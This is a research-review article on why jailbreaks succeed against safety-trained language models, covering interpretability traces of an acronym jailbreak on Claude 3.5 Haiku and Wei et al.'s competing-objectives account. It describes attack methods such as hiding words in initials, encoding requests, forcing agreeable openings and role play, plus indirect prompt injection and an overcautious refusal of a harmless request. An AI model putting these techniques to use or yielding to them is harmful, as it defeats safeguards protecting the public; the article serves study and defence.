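# How jailbreak attacks exploit competing internal features in safety-trained language models

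## Refusal, jailbreaks and the internal features of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse.

People usually find jailbreaks by trying prompts and reading the answers, which shows that a safeguard failed but not how. To explain the failure, researchers have to examine the numbers that the model computes between taking in the request and writing the answer. This kind of study is called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and warn that even confirming a mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control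 over the model's behaviour.

### How a model writes, and what its training rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model produces new tokens one at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the text includes the model's own earlier output, the second sentence of an answer depends on both the request and the first sentence.

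The model produces a refusal in the same way, token by token. It gives a high probability to a first word that typically opens a refusal, and the rest follows from there. If the software samples tokens at random from the model's probabilities, the model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

Developers produce this behaviour in stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Pretraining lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the tokens x₁, x₂, … of a text. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. This objective rewards helpfulness and caution only where they make the next token easier to predict.

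Next, in instruction tuning, developers collect requests with suitable answers and train the model to predict those answers, usually with the same formula applied only to the answer's tokens. This rewards the model for imitating the examples. In preference training, people or other models compare several whole answers to one request, and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its score serves as the reward.

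Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can include refusals in the fine-tuning examples or have raters prefer them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimization. All the training stages adjust the same weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes.

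### Jailbreaks and neighbouring attacks

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user uses prompts to try to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine text from sources of unequal trust into one input, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message and sometimes a web page. An instruction injected into the less trusted text competes with the more trusted instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in a document or page that the model will later process, and the user may be the victim. For example, an instruction on a web page could cause an assistant to forward private mail, even though nobody asked for anything its safety training covers. The two attacks can overlap, since an attacker can inject a jailbreak.

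A person who controls the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. The retrained model complies with plainly worded requests. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever produced refusals before is still there while the model answers, but something in the prompt has kept it from working. Arditi and colleagues, however, use the word "jailbreak" for an edit of the weights, which would count under NIST's scheme as an attack that requires control of the model.

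### The residual stream, attention heads and features

Today's chatbots share a design called the transformer. For every token position it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. This is the model's internal state at that position. It begins as a code for the token itself and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it:

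state after the layer = state before + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output, so researchers can break its state down into the contributions of separate components.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head's work as reading and writing. The head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, takes information from the residual stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. It cannot use information from later tokens. So whatever the model computes over the words of a request can affect the first word of the answer only if attention heads carry it forward. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements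 at the formatting tokens that chat software places between the user's message and the answer, where the request is complete and the model has written nothing yet.

Single neurons are unreliable for interpreting a model's internal state, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions in the space of states. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept or a tendency, such as "harmful request". Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if it both predicts the concept and influences the related behaviour. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, a line in the space of states along which the concept grows stronger or weaker. They add that a direction that controls refusal may not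 be the only way the model represents refusal.

### Finding a direction

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, which learns from the model's recorded states to tell whether a concept is present. The probe can be a simple linear or logistic regression, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes.

The difference of means needs no training. In the version that Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, use, one runs the model on prompts with a property and on prompts without it, records the states at one layer and one token position, and computes

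v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ is the average state with the property, m₋ is the average without it, and the division gives v a length of 1. Small samples are enough in practice. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each.

Suppose a model's states consist of two numbers, and its states average (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction v = (1, 0). The score of a new state h on this direction is h · v, the sum of the products of matching entries. A state at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, which is nearer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, (h · v)v. This leaves (2.5, 4) − (2.5, 0) = (0, 4), with the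 second entry unchanged regardless of what it represents.

The formula captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including ones nobody meant to study. The model refuses most harmful prompts, so one contrast can mix its recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. Chua and colleagues extract separate directions for the two by measuring at different token positions.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

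Probes and differences of means require a researcher to name the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts itself. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the model's states from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Its training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the state, according to Zhang and colleagues. Researchers then label each feature by the texts that activate it. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate an MLP's computation, predicting its output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs with transcoders. On an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model picked the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts.

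Researchers can correct such a replacement for its errors on one prompt and then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens and the remaining errors. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing a jailbreak among other cases, and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

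### From correlation to cause

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Suppose the two-number model picks its answer from the second number alone. A probe on the first number could still sort harmful from harmless prompts without a mistake, even though erasing that number would not change any answer. To find a cause rather than a correlation, researchers change the model's internal state while it runs and observe how the output changes.

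Removing activity along a direction is called ablation. If the model stops refusing once a researcher has removed a direction from its states, refusal on those prompts required that direction. Adding activity is called steering, and it tests whether a direction is enough to cause a behaviour. In the example, adding (2, 0) to a typical harmless state at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), the harmful average. If the model now refuses a harmless request, adding activity along that direction was enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests for refusal, and both gave positive results.

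*MURANO* (2026) describes patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. Repeating this across layers and positions locates the information that determines the output.

Lindsey and colleagues combine these ideas in a harmless example. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin, and the attribution graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified with a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. A probe for "Texas" could have shown that the information was present, but not that the model used it to produce the answer.

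These tests have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines their results relative to a specified distribution of inputs, so a direction that proves necessary on one set of prompts may not be necessary on another. If ablating a component has no effect, that is weak evidence that the component plays no part, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Strong steering can also put the model into states that no ordinary prompt produces, in which case it shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that it normally does.

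### Attack success rate and its judge

Researchers use the attack success rate to measure whether a jailbreak works and whether blocking some feature weakens it. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the jailbreak gets a harmful answer, according to a stated test. The test may be a person's judgment, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with scoring instructions.

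The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. For the attack that translates requests into little-used languages, a judge that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A second judge, a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers reviewed the selected answers of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

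A judge with a good overall record can still distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be 50% for two models. If the judge catches 90% of successes on the first and miscounts 30% of failures, it reports 60%. If the figures on the second are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the models are equally safe.

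The number of attempts also matters, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each without a jailbreak, and half of the requests still counted as successes under the stricter judge.

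*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges of harmful answers with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample leans towards hard cases, since people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers labelled 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful.

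Answers that change course partway through are especially hard to score. The phrase test that Arditi and colleagues used counts an answer as a refusal if a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" appears anywhere in it, even after a harmful paragraph. The same answer could well reach 3 on the five-level scale and count as a successful attack. Arditi and colleagues also used a classifier to score the harmfulness of the content separately.

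## One jailbreak traced word by word: Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a trace of a single jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four harmless words. It asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled, answering immediately instead of reasoning first. The model wrote the hidden word, gave one sentence of instructions, then began a new sentence with "However" and declined to go into detail.

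That last step is a late refusal, meaning the model refuses after it has begun to comply. Because the safeguard fails and then recovers within one answer, researchers can compare the model's internal states a few words apart.

The trace uses attribution graphs built from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can add to every later layer. Each graph explains a single token, so the researchers drew graphs for several tokens of the answer.

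### How the model refuses the direct request

For comparison, the researchers also asked the model outright how to make a bomb. It refused, and its first word was "I", as in most of Claude's refusals. A graph for that token therefore shows reasonably well how the refusal starts.

In this graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate more specific features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those combine with features for user-assistant dialogue to activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which raises the probability of "I". Fine-tuning appears to assemble this cluster from narrower concepts of harm learned in pretraining.

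The refusal depends on the combination of topic and requested act. Claude 3.5 Haiku readily answers a plain question about how to detect a bomb, although that question is also about bombs.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports a similar result in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. It pairs harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones and copies internal states from the harmful run into the harmless one. In its examples, on hacking, pornography and car theft, the states that best induce a refusal are in the early to middle layers, at the word that names the harm. A prompt that hides this word in initials has no token for it.

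### Spelling the word without representing it

The attribution graph shows that the model writes the correctly decoded word at the start of its answer without first working out the topic. Features for one of the four words combine with features for taking initials to promote a particular letter at a particular place in the output. Several such operations run in parallel, and the model does not internally combine their results into the concept of a bomb.

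The model combines these results only in the output probabilities. One group of features raises the score of every token with the right first letter, another raises the score of tokens with the right second letter, and so on. The correct word scores highest because several groups raise its score, even though no feature for its meaning is involved. The model's mistakes fit this account, since it almost always gets the first three letters right but has a roughly 10% probability of getting the ending wrong. The researchers were surprised that one cluster of letter features does not help the correct output.

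Measurements taken while the model reads the request show very little harm recognition, the internal signal that a request or text is harmful. Just before the answer begins, two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals reach only about 2% of their level under the direct request. A less specific feature that often accompanies refusals reaches 30%. Another feature responds to the words "make one". Its strongest examples concern weapons, but it also responds to making other things. The disguise therefore keeps most of the harm signal from forming, so the model has little to override when it starts to answer.

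### Why the finished word does not stop the answer

Once the model has written the word, it can read it like any other token and no longer needs to assemble letters, but it still does not refuse. On this token, Lindsey and colleagues found two plausible harm-related features, active at about 30% and 10% of the highest levels they reached under the direct request.

The next few words restate the task. According to the graphs, they come mainly from copying, from repeating patterns in the text, and from grammar. No strong path leads towards a refusal. At this point the model represents both a bomb and a request for instructions, but it has apparently not connected them. The specific features for making a bomb stay inactive on the decoded word and become active only on the model's restatement of the task. The researchers suspect that the attention heads failed to combine the two pieces of information.

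To test this, they activated one of the specific features early, on the decoded word, at ten times the level it later reached by itself. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. They also tried a range of strengths for early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in general contexts. The probability of refusal rose from negligible to at most 6% and refusal never became the most likely outcome, although the model sometimes refused before the next sentence.

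The contrast supports the idea that the model hadn't connected the topic to the request, since strengthening the topic signal alone did little. However, ten times the natural level is strong steering, so the test doesn't show how much of the feature the model would need in ordinary use.

### Inside the sentence

By the time the model has restated the task, its bomb-making features, measured as it writes its answer, are about 80% as active as they are under the direct request. Yet the model has only about a 5% chance of writing "I" next and going on to refuse.

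That figure is for one exact wording. When the researchers replaced one of the four words with another that starts with the same letter, the model refused with high probability at the same point. The hidden word and the request were unchanged, so small differences in the surrounding text can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

After the verb that opens the instructions, the model assigns a 56% probability to the first specific ingredient. It can still refuse at this point while keeping the sentence grammatical. In about 30% of completions, it names the contents only vaguely and adds a clause declining to specify them.

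Once the model has named an ingredient, this option almost disappears. The researchers examined the plausible alternatives at each following position by hand, and whichever one they chose, the model was very likely to keep listing ingredients until it reached a full stop or a comma that ended the clause. They attribute this to syntax and to self-consistency, meaning that each new word has to fit what the model has already written. The tendency to continue existing text in a way that fits it is more generally called continuation pressure.

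### The turn at the full stop

After the full stop, the model writes "However". In the graph for this word, features for harmful requests combine with "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops and similar punctuation. The bomb-making features, which are active on the model's own earlier words, feed into the harmful-request features, as they do when the request is made directly.

The same graph contains a second way of refusing, in which one cluster of refusal features makes "However" less likely and "I", the opening of a direct refusal, more likely. The new-sentence features therefore seem to influence the form of the refusal, but the graph alone cannot show whether the refusal itself depends on them.

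Lindsey and colleagues tested this by clamping the new-sentence features to zero, which means holding them at zero while the model runs. They did it in two ways, with opposite results:

- In the first version, they froze the attention patterns, so that every head kept reading from the same tokens as in the original run. The model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly.
- In the second, they let the heads recompute where to read. The model then went on complying.

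With attention frozen, the information behind the refusal still arrived, and the new-sentence features affected only the opening word. When the attention heads could respond to the change, the refusal disappeared. The new-sentence features probably help direct some heads to the earlier tokens that carry information about harm, but the experiment does not identify those heads or tokens.

The jailbreak became somewhat more effective with a variant of the prompt that led the model to write its answer without sentence breaks, which supports the same conclusion.

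### Does grammar delay the refusal?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. It describes features that push the model to finish a sentence even when it has detected that it should refuse. The model "only managed to pivot to refusal after completing a grammatically coherent sentence", according to the summary. The technical paper makes the weaker claim that the probabilities are broadly consistent with this idea. The argument needs four premises, which the experiments support to different degrees.

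There is good evidence that the model detects the danger before the sentence ends. The specific danger features reach about 80% of their baseline level mid-sentence, and the early activation test shows that a feature of this kind can trigger harmful-request features and a refusal.

**At that strength, recognition would normally produce a refusal.** This is plausible because the model refuses the direct request when its danger features are only slightly stronger. But grammar is not the only difference between the two cases. In the jailbreak, the model is replying to a different prompt and has already written several words of compliance, and 80% may fall just short of some threshold. The early activation test cannot settle this, because it used a much stronger signal and acted on a one-word reply that the model could end with a full stop, so grammar was no obstacle to refusing.

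The evidence is weakest for the claim that grammar and self-consistency hold the refusal back, because it consists mainly of output probabilities and the researchers' reading of them. The published tests do not include the decisive experiment, which would suppress the features for grammar and self-consistency mid-sentence and check whether the refusal came sooner. Grammar also cannot be the whole explanation, since about 30% of completions after the opening verb combined correct grammar with a refusal. The model's tendency to continue a familiar kind of text, such as a list of ingredients, could produce much the same probabilities. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a jailbreak that exploits this tendency.

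**A new sentence lets the model refuse.** On this prompt, the clamping test with unfrozen attention and the variant without sentence breaks both support this claim. But a sentence boundary is not enough by itself. The model complied after the full stop that followed the decoded word, when the harm features were still weak. It refused after the next full stop, once the specific danger features had become active.

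The tests are therefore good evidence that this late refusal required both specific recognition of the danger and the features of a new sentence. The hypothesis that grammar held back a refusal until then is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly on this model.

### A disguise that made refusal more likely

A month later, in work they described as preliminary, Chen and Lindsey (2025) reported in *Circuits Updates* on a related prompt that failed as a jailbreak. The prompt gives the dangerous word as separate letters instead of hiding it in initials. They had expected the model to come closer to complying than it did with the direct request, but still refuse.

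In the graph for the refusal, the model puts the letters together and recognizes the word. Bomb and weapon features then become active, and these activate features for harmful requests and refusals. But the graph has no features for making a bomb. The word "make" contributes only weakly, through one early harmful-request feature. This suggests that replacing the verb with a harmless one should not change the response, so the researchers tested this by asking how to detect a bomb instead.

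| How the word appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written plainly | Refuses | Answers |
| Spelled out in separate letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in initials | Begins to comply, then refuses | Answers |

The model also refused a short question about detection in which only the dangerous word was spelled out, so the instructions around the letters did not cause the refusal. Further tests that compared only prompts and answers confirmed that the model was more likely to refuse when the word was spelled out than when the question was written normally. Disguising a word can therefore weaken a safeguard or trigger it, depending on the disguise.

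When the user made the harmless request, which was about detecting a bomb, the model mistakenly declined to give advice about creating explosives or weapons. A graph for the word "creating" traced it to the concept of a bomb combined with features for naming something that the model would refuse. Chen and Lindsey infer that the opening words had committed the model to a refusal, and that it then filled in a plausible harmful act. By this account, self-consistency can lead the model to complete a mistaken refusal, just as it can lead the model to finish a harmful sentence.

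They tested the explanation by suppressing groups of features, setting each to −10 times its normal activity:

- Suppressing the features that promote the word "bomb" reduced the activity of the features for "making" to 1% of its original level. The model now declined to help with identifying or detecting specific people or groups, which Claude does refuse but which has nothing to do with bombs.
- Suppressing the features for an assistant refusing removed the activity for "making" altogether. The model continued with "bomb detection", which correctly describes the request but is a topic it does not normally refuse.

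In the second test, the opening words still stated a refusal, and the model completed it even though its refusal features were suppressed. This suggests that text already written can sustain a refusal with little input from the signal that started it. The tests explain how the model chose the object of its refusal, but not why it started to refuse.

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) also shows how much the opening of an answer can affect whether the model refuses, for a different attack that appends a string of text to the request. The researchers removed a circuit associated with the jailbreak, then had the edited model generate the first token of the answer and the original model write the rest. The edited model avoided the opening "Sure", and the answers became refusals containing "I cannot".

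### What the graphs leave out

This account covers one prompt and its close variants on one model. The researchers chose a case in which their method had worked, and they call such cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some cases. They expect different jailbreaks to use different mechanisms. The prompt also told the model to answer without reasoning first. A newer model that writes out its reasoning could spell the hidden word there and recognize the danger before answering, but this case does not test that.

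Attribution graphs don't show how attention patterns form, which is a particular weakness here. The two most important steps, the failure to join the topic with the request and the return of refusal at the new sentence, both appear to depend on attention. The evidence for both comes from interventions, and activating the danger feature early produced a refusal only when the attention patterns could change.

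A graph also shows only active features, so it can explain why the model restated the task but not, directly, why a refusal circuit stayed inactive after the decoded word. The researchers had to compare the jailbreak with the direct request to find the missing features.

Chen and Lindsey tried to trace the harmful-request features in the spelled-out prompt back to their source, but they mostly reached error nodes. These nodes represent the transcoder's remaining errors, and nobody can interpret them or trace them further back, which leaves another gap in the explanation. The spelled-out word may resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but Chen and Lindsey found no feature for disguised text that would confirm this.

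An interpretable feature's label can be too specific if the texts it is based on are too similar. One feature in the "bomb" group seemed, from its displayed examples, to be about making bombs. Its activation reached 113.5% of the highest level among those examples on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb", but only 89.3% on a plain request for instructions. It also responded to a username and to a bomb emoji. The account of the March jailbreak depends on labels precise enough to separate the general topic from the specific danger.

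The intervention method holds the changed activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct predictions. Because the match is guaranteed, it provides very little evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as an immediate refusal or the disappearance of "However".

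### Has later work repeated the finding?

No later circuit-tracing study appears to have reproduced the whole sequence, in which the model processes the letters separately, recognizes the request late, and refuses at the next sentence, on another prompt or model, though several have supplied missing tools or tested related mechanisms.

The most relevant new tool addresses attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a head reads from a particular token. A head computes a score for each pair of positions from the internal states at both. If one writes each state as a sum of features, the score becomes

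score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here fᵢ are the features at the current position and gⱼ those at the earlier one, aᵢ and bⱼ are their activities, and W is the head's matrix. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention to the earlier token. Applying the formula to the jailbreak could show whether new-sentence features pair with harm features and draw attention to them. Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their examples concern repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and checking simple statements.

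Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the same approach to study how harmful intent affects this model. They added a statement of harmful intent to each of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. In most cases the model still represented which answer was correct, but its attention heads no longer reliably read from that answer. The researchers traced this to a refusal feature that interacts negatively with features for harmful phrases and so lowers the heads' attention. When they steered against this single feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

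This makes the missing part of the jailbreak account more plausible, since it shows harm and refusal features changing the same model's output through attention. It does not establish that a new sentence triggers the process. In these tests, the model withheld a correct answer from the start, whereas in the jailbreak it had to abandon an answer it had already begun.

Evidence from other models covers only parts of the sequence. In an August 2025 review of replications, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. The review's examples again include features for the letters within a word, which fits the first stage of the Haiku case, but they do not include a jailbreak. Lindsey and colleagues also describe each graph as a record of one run, not of a general algorithm, so a general claim about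 sentence endings would require comparisons across many prompts.

*Appendix*, from the security company Zenity Labs, applies attribution graphs to jailbreaks on the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. Changing individual features could turn refusals into compliance and a partly compliant answer into a firm refusal. As with Claude, error nodes prevented a complete explanation. The tests cover the opening of the answer, not what happens when a sentence ends.

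In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tested 30 attack prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, four of which succeeded. They compared each attack with a harmless prompt and measured how much the harmless prompt's 20 strongest paths changed in strength. Larger changes correlated with success (r = 0.461, 95% interval 0.189 to 0.722). Setting the three most prominent new features to zero did not restore refusal in any of the four successful cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect is spread over many features.

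The correlation is based on only four successes, so it is a lead at best. The comparison prompts also ask about subjects such as photosynthesis, which give the model no reason to refuse. Safety features would hardly be active on those prompts, so the study's finding that their suppression does not predict success is little evidence about whether jailbreaks suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues could observe suppression because they compared the disguised request with the same request stated plainly.

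## Conflicts built in by training: competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku does not explain why safety training left the model open to such a prompt. The best-known explanation came two years earlier in *Jailbroken*, where Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They could not look inside the commercial models they studied, so they reasoned from how developers train models and how the models answered.

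### The two failure modes

A prompt exploits competing objectives when it puts the goals of pretraining and instruction tuning in conflict with the goal of safety training. The model must then either follow the instructions and continue the text naturally, or refuse. One kind of attack asks the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless by itself, but in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. Another sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Many role-play prompts also exploit competing objectives, because they give many instructions about how a character must speak.

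Mismatched generalization occurs when a prompt lies outside the inputs that safety training covered but within what the model learned to handle in pretraining. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied. A model may therefore learn to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without being trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. Ciphers, rare languages, split words and unusual output formats can have the same effect. The model processes the request correctly and answers it "without safety considerations", as Wei and colleagues put it.

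### The experiment of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests. They took or adapted these from the two companies' own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, so the developers had already had a chance to train against the requests. The researchers labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and counted every on-topic answer as a successful attack, whatever its quality.

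| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening requested | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting requested instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Best combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
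| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The controls are more informative than the highest rates. Asking for an agreeable opening and asking for a neutral greeting both specify the response's first words, so the gap between their success rates suggests that the content of the opening matters. However, the counts are small, since 22% is seven requests and 6% is two. The researchers then ran the three best attacks on 317 new requests generated by GPT-4, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The best attack succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

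A popular role-play prompt that worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4 worked for none on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and it remained vulnerable to other attacks. All three models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### The competing-objectives argument, step by step

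The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards a model for continuing text fluently, for following instructions and for avoiding harm.
2. Some prompts make these goals demand different answers.
3. The model learned how to weigh the goals from a limited set of cases.
4. So on some other prompts the weighting will tip towards compliance.

Developers' own accounts of training support the first premise. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method they take to underlie GPT-4. In simplified form, its reinforcement learning maximizes

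reward(x, y) − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model) + γ · log p(pretraining text)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, and KL a measure of how far the probabilities of the two models differ. The weights β and γ set how much the model gives up in reward to stay close to its starting point and to keep predicting ordinary text. Wei and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and pretraining is inherent even during safety training. The formula alone doesn't show which way the trade-off goes on a given prompt. If the starting model already refuses, staying close to it favours refusal.

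The clearest evidence for the second premise comes from reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained some on comparisons of helpfulness, some on comparisons of harmlessness and some on both. One test measures how often a reward model scores a refusal above a dangerous answer. The harmlessness models did so 96% of the time, the helpfulness models 0.2% and the mixed models 42%. The two goals require different scores for the same pair of answers, and adding helpfulness data to the harmlessness data cut accuracy on this test by more than half.

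Continuing text fluently can also conflict with refusing. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, compared finished harmful questions with versions that break off mid-sentence, on six open models. The unfinished versions had the higher attack success rate on every model, and refusals tended to come only after the sentence had ended. The effect varied a good deal with the kind of unfinished sentence, and two of the nine kinds made the models safer than the finished question did. This fits the idea that an unfinished prompt works when a refusal would read oddly after it. Any harmfulness score above zero counted as a success, so the rates include mild lapses.

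Kim and colleagues also tested the third premise by training a Llama model to refuse abruptly on three of the nine kinds. The model improved clearly on one of these and hardly at all on the other two. On most of the kinds left out of the training, it changed little or got worse. It seems to have learned particular phrases rather than the general idea of a harmful sentence left open. The same training raised the attack success rate on a Qwen model, which tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing outright.

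The conclusion does not follow strictly from the premises, because a model can learn a good general rule from limited cases. Claude v1.3 faced the same conflict as GPT-4 when asked to open its reply agreeably, and it refused every time. The premises make it likely that some prompts will get through, and the experiments confirm this, but the premises don't establish how many such prompts there are or how hard they are to find.

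### A conflict in training and a competition inside one answer

"Competing objectives" is a claim about training. Objectives can conflict in training without producing features that compete while the model writes, and the reverse is also possible. Training might settle the conflict by producing a single rule, such as refusing whenever harm recognition passes a threshold. A jailbreak would then succeed by weakening harm recognition, even though no feature opposes refusal. Conversely, features raise the probability of different next words in any language model, including one trained only to predict text.

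To link competing training goals to competing internal features, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without one of the goals and find the components that the goal shaped. They would then have to show that these components push the answer in opposite directions during an actual jailbreak, and that weakening the ones that promote compliance restores the refusal.

Tanwar and Atanasova have done the first part, on 54 small reward models. They identified the neurons most active on each goal's data and found that about half were shared by both goals, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

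They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness model into the mixed models, and did the same from the harmlessness model. They scored each pair of copies +1 if both changed performance in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests it was close to zero, so the opposition is clear only for harmlessness. This is the best evidence so far that a conflict in training can persist inside a network. But the study did not involve jailbreaks, and it examined reward models, which score answers rather than write them. A chat model trained on those scores may not develop similar neurons.

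The hidden-word prompt from the Haiku trace is hard to classify under either label. Before the answer began, the disguise kept most harm features inactive, which looks like mismatched generalization. Later in the sentence, the danger features were close to their usual strength and the model still continued, which looks like competing objectives. A single label for the whole prompt would miss one of these stages, and each label fits its own stage only loosely. Spelling the word out in separate letters is also an unusual way to write it, yet that made Haiku more likely to refuse, so an unfamiliar form does not by itself put a prompt outside what safety training covers.

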